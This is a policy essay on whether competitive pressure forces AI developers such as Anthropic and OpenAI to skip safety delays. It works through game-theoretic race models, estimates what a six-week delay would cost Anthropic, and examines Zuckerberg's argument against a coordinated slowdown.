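OpenAI's leaders moved closer to Amodei's position on common limits. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common capability thresholds for developers, and Altman praised the idea. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that their statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or means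 of enforcement.

Anthropic picked a date and waited alone, whereas a shared threshold takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Suppose developers agree not to go beyond some level of hacking skill until they have adequate safeguards. One company reaches it in March and its nearest rival in June. If the safeguards take three months to build, the first company loses its entire lead while it waits. The leader therefore gives up the most under such an agreement and needs to know that its rival will also stop in June.

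## Whether competition forced these decisions: the arguments

The company that reaches a shared threshold first has the most to lose by stopping, so its managers can always say that competition leaves them no choice. People who follow the industry disagree about whether that is true. Some think any developer that stops alone will lose its influence over the technology, while others think the developers could have waited longer but chose to grow. Dario Amodei believes a careful leading developer can raise its rivals' standards, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees no need for a general slowdown.

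### Losing influence by stopping

In his September essay, Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The same reasoning can apply between companies. In Time, Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, rejects the argument that if a safer lab pauses, the future might be "in the hands of a more reckless lab". Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

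The argument that competition forced these decisions is most convincing when the alternative is leaving the market altogether. If a developer left, its customers would quickly switch to another coding agent, so the public would be no safer. The developer would lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, the new models it does that research on, and probably some of its standing with legislators.

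A developer that delays a launch by a few months does not necessarily lose its influence. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release that spring, yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* TheZvi adds that a company can promote better standards from second place. It is unclear how far a developer could fall behind before rivals and governments stopped listening to it, and a company that wants to launch has an interest in believing that even a small lag would be enough.

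### How a race makes developers careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of the idea that competition forces developers to take risks. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

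A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, because each has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so has less reason to make its own victory safe.

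The table gives the risk of disaster for the same µ and enmity, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance. When every team's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. At an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were more careful, the runner-up could gain by undercutting it on safety. With two teams and full knowledge, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 42 to 23 percent.

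Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race.

Parts of this model fit coding agents badly. It assumes a finish line and a single winner, whose AI is the only one that can do harm. In practice, developers sell competing agents at the same time, the second-best company still earns billions, and every careless agent on sale adds to the danger. The model is more realistic about the effect of a narrow lead. Anthropic's policy commits it to wait only while it has a significant lead or when its rivals are well protected.

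The number of teams is debatable. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models, so two looks like a low count. Developers can test a rival's released model but not the one the rival is still training, so their knowledge of each other puts them somewhere between the table's second and third rows.

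### When waiting is the better choice

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) studies the opposite question of when companies would cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time. They define cooperation as each company investing enough in safety on the understanding that the others will too, while still competing on everything else.

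Their model has four possible results for a developer, which they label a to d. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses numerical examples to show how much the results depend on the danger. In her games, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Building is safe in the first game, but in the others it has a 50 or 100 percent chance of destroying everything both players own.

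| Result for the first developer | Label | Safe to build | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It waits, the rival builds | b | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| It builds, the rival waits | c | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | d | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the first game, building is better whatever the rival does, as in an arms race. When disaster is certain, waiting is always better. Between these two cases, a player does best by copying the rival. With Grace's numbers, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent.

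Askell and colleagues show how much one developer must trust the other in the middle case. Let p be the first developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will wait. It should wait if p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d, where a and b are its payoffs from waiting when the rival waits or builds, and c and d are its payoffs from building in the same two cases. At a 50 percent risk of disaster, p has to be above 80 percent. A developer that is 70 percent sure its rival will wait will therefore build, even though both would be better off if both waited.

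A developer has more reason to wait if it trusts its rival more (p), gains more when both wait (a), loses less by waiting alone (b), gains less by exploiting a rival's restraint (c), or expects a worse result when nobody waits (d). For example, if a developer lost 7 units instead of 10 by waiting alone, the trust required in the middle case would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

A developer of coding agents loses relatively little by waiting while its competitors launch, because its older models keep selling and customers who leave can come back. Askell and colleagues assume an advantage to being first, but warn that it may not exist in AI. It probably exists to some degree in coding, because a popular agent gives its developer examples of its failures and helps the developer's staff build the next model.

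Trust is a bigger problem because, as The New Indian Express observes, a data centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The newspaper compares this to the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, which covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because countries could not detect them from a distance.

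Evaluators inside the companies might help, but the two models have different implications for how much the evaluators should reveal. A developer would be more willing to wait if it learned that a rival was finishing its safeguards, as Askell and colleagues suggest, but it might hurry if it learned that the same rival was only two weeks behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. An evaluator could avoid causing this rush by reporting on a company's precautions without disclosing how capable its unreleased models are.

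A preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, models a race between unequal players. According to The New Indian Express, one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its supply of chips does not end it. The article applies this to the United States and China. If it also holds between companies, a developer that pauses should tell its rivals in detail what danger it saw.

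### Are the developers really in a race?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people can race without having a good reason to. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. None of the cities knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is no evidence either way.

In her 2022 essay, she also lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, such as human cloning and genetic changes to human embryos. Many countries restricted these without an explicit agreement. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. So a technology can be stopped even if it promises large benefits. But most of these examples depended on regulators or strong public disapproval,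 and few involved a company giving up a product that already earned billions.

In another of Grace's models, safety work can be worthwhile even when the rival is racing as fast as it can. In her example, full investment in safety reduces a developer's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero, but half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. The developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because a fairly safe AI built by the rival is better than a dangerous one of its own. This result depends on the rival using the research.

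Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks careful developers can make it much smaller. That is plausible, but in Grace's games a developer that believes it can build safely will think it is in the first column, where it should always build, even if its rivals and the public think it is in the second.

Grace's argument works best for AI so dangerous that its makers would suffer along with everyone else. With today's coding agents, most of the harm from hacking would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. The developer can therefore face the incentives of an arms race even when society would clearly be better off if everyone waited.

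### What a six-week delay would cost

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race" and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He opposes letting the industry regulate itself. Tech Trenches is blunter about Anthropic's delayed training run: "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule." On this view, the developers could have shown more restraint but preferred growth.

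A rough calculation shows how much room Anthropic had. TheZvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, slightly below the figures the company later filed. Six weeks is just under half a quarter. Revenue that grows 45 percent in a quarter grows about 20 percent in half a quarter, because 1.204 × 1.204 is 1.45. If a delay pushed the whole growth path back by half a quarter, revenue at each later date would be lower by

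1 − 1/√1.45 ≈ 17 percent.

On $16.8 billion, that is roughly $2.9 billion. Counting exactly six of the quarter's thirteen weeks gives 16 percent, or about $2.6 billion.

This is close to the most that such a delay would cost in one quarter, because it assumes that all growth depends on the new model. But customers can also give an older agent more work, new customers can sign up for it, and more chips can let the developer serve people it had been turning away. If the new model accounted for only half the growth rate, the loss would be about $1.5 billion. If growth were 4 percent a month, the slower rate that Blodget calculated for September, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about 5 percent, or $0.9 billion a quarter.

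The calculation leaves out customers who never return. If the delay permanently cost Anthropic 2 percent of its revenue, the company would lose $336 million a quarter, and after a little over two years these losses would equal the $2.9 billion shortfall. The calculation also omits any loss of technical lead, any rise in the cost of raising money, and the shortfall in later quarters if revenue keeps growing fast. It also leaves out a possible benefit of delay, which is that a safer release might avoid lawsuits and repairs.

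Even $2.9 billion is only about 2 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September. The critics are therefore right that it could afford a six-week delay, and probably several. A one-year delay would be harder to afford. If Anthropic's growth had been set back a year, its third-quarter revenue would have been what it was a year earlier, which was less than the $4.6 billion it took in during all of 2025. It would still have owed its suppliers the fixed payments it had agreed to when it expected to be much larger.

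Anthropic's defenders can also reply that revenue is the wrong measure. According to TheZvi, the prospectus presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If so, a delay in training would do Anthropic more harm than the lost sales alone. But Anthropic chose that plan, so this reply partly supports the critics. Competition explains why abandoning the plan now would hurt the company, but not why Anthropic committed so much money to it.

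### Pulling rivals' standards up

Amodei defends this strategy as a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that others have to compete with it on safety. In his November essay, quoted by TheZvi, he writes that when recruits say a responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

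This is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the companies or practices. The best public example is probably OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, which didn't require delaying a launch. A race to the top may work well for precautions that are fairly cheap and easy for recruits to notice, but less well for holding a finished product back from sale.

TheZvi's main objection is that Anthropic is competing on capability as well as safety. To show that safety is good for business, it has to keep building and selling more powerful models, which encourages its rivals to hurry too. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think better standards justify the faster development. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want the job, which would mislead other companies about what candidates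 care about.

The timing of the written rules doesn't clearly support Amodei either. OpenAI adopted a clause about careless rivals in 2025, and Anthropic made its promises to delay conditional on rivals in 2026. There is no evidence that one copied the other, but both companies' promises became weaker.

Experience in older industries suggests that good examples work better when they are enforced. Askell and colleagues compare two voluntary safety programmes, one run by American chemical companies and the other by operators of nuclear power plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

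### Zuckerberg's case against a general slowdown

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, a few days after Amodei proposed one. He argued that customers won't want agents that ignore their wishes, and that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom, says competition can ensure safer*. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg expects trust to become one of the main differences between competing models. Companies that cause harm also face lawsuits.

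Zuckerberg's example was Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and make purchases with the user's approval. Meta held it back for several months to make it safer and more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits his argument well. The model's faults would have hurt paying customers directly, so shelving it made commercial sense whether or not rivals agreed to wait.

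The argument is much weaker when the user is a criminal and the agent does exactly what he asks. He wants an obedient agent that is good at hacking, and his victims have no say in what he buys. Askell and colleagues write that companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders unless the law makes them pay for that harm. Customers also can't judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, and a company can't compensate everyone harmed by a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Amodei and TheZvi want to keep legal liability but doubt that it is enough.

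Drug companies also profit from reaching the market quickly, but they don't generally compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customer pressure make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If AI developers faced similar rules, Zuckerberg's claim that each company has enough reason to be careful would be more convincing.

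He has a point about the risks of coordination, since an agreement to delay products could protect the leading companies from competition, whatever its purpose. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for exemptions from competition law while calling for new regulation, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*. Askell and colleagues distinguish between a price war, which hurts companies but helps their customers, and a race to cut safety, which can hurt both. An agreement on minimum safeguards would therefore be easier to defend than one that set release dates.

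Zuckerberg also urged AI developers to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and said Meta had committed to this. Anthropic would not have met that standard in the first half of 2026, when less than a third of its computing spending went to serving customers. But the two uses overlap for coding agents, because AI developers also use these agents to build their next models.

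Meta's delay of Muse is some evidence that a company can delay a product when its competitors don't, although Zuckerberg didn't say what Meta lost by waiting. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it could postpone an agent without risking its main business. Anthropic depends much more on the products it would be delaying.
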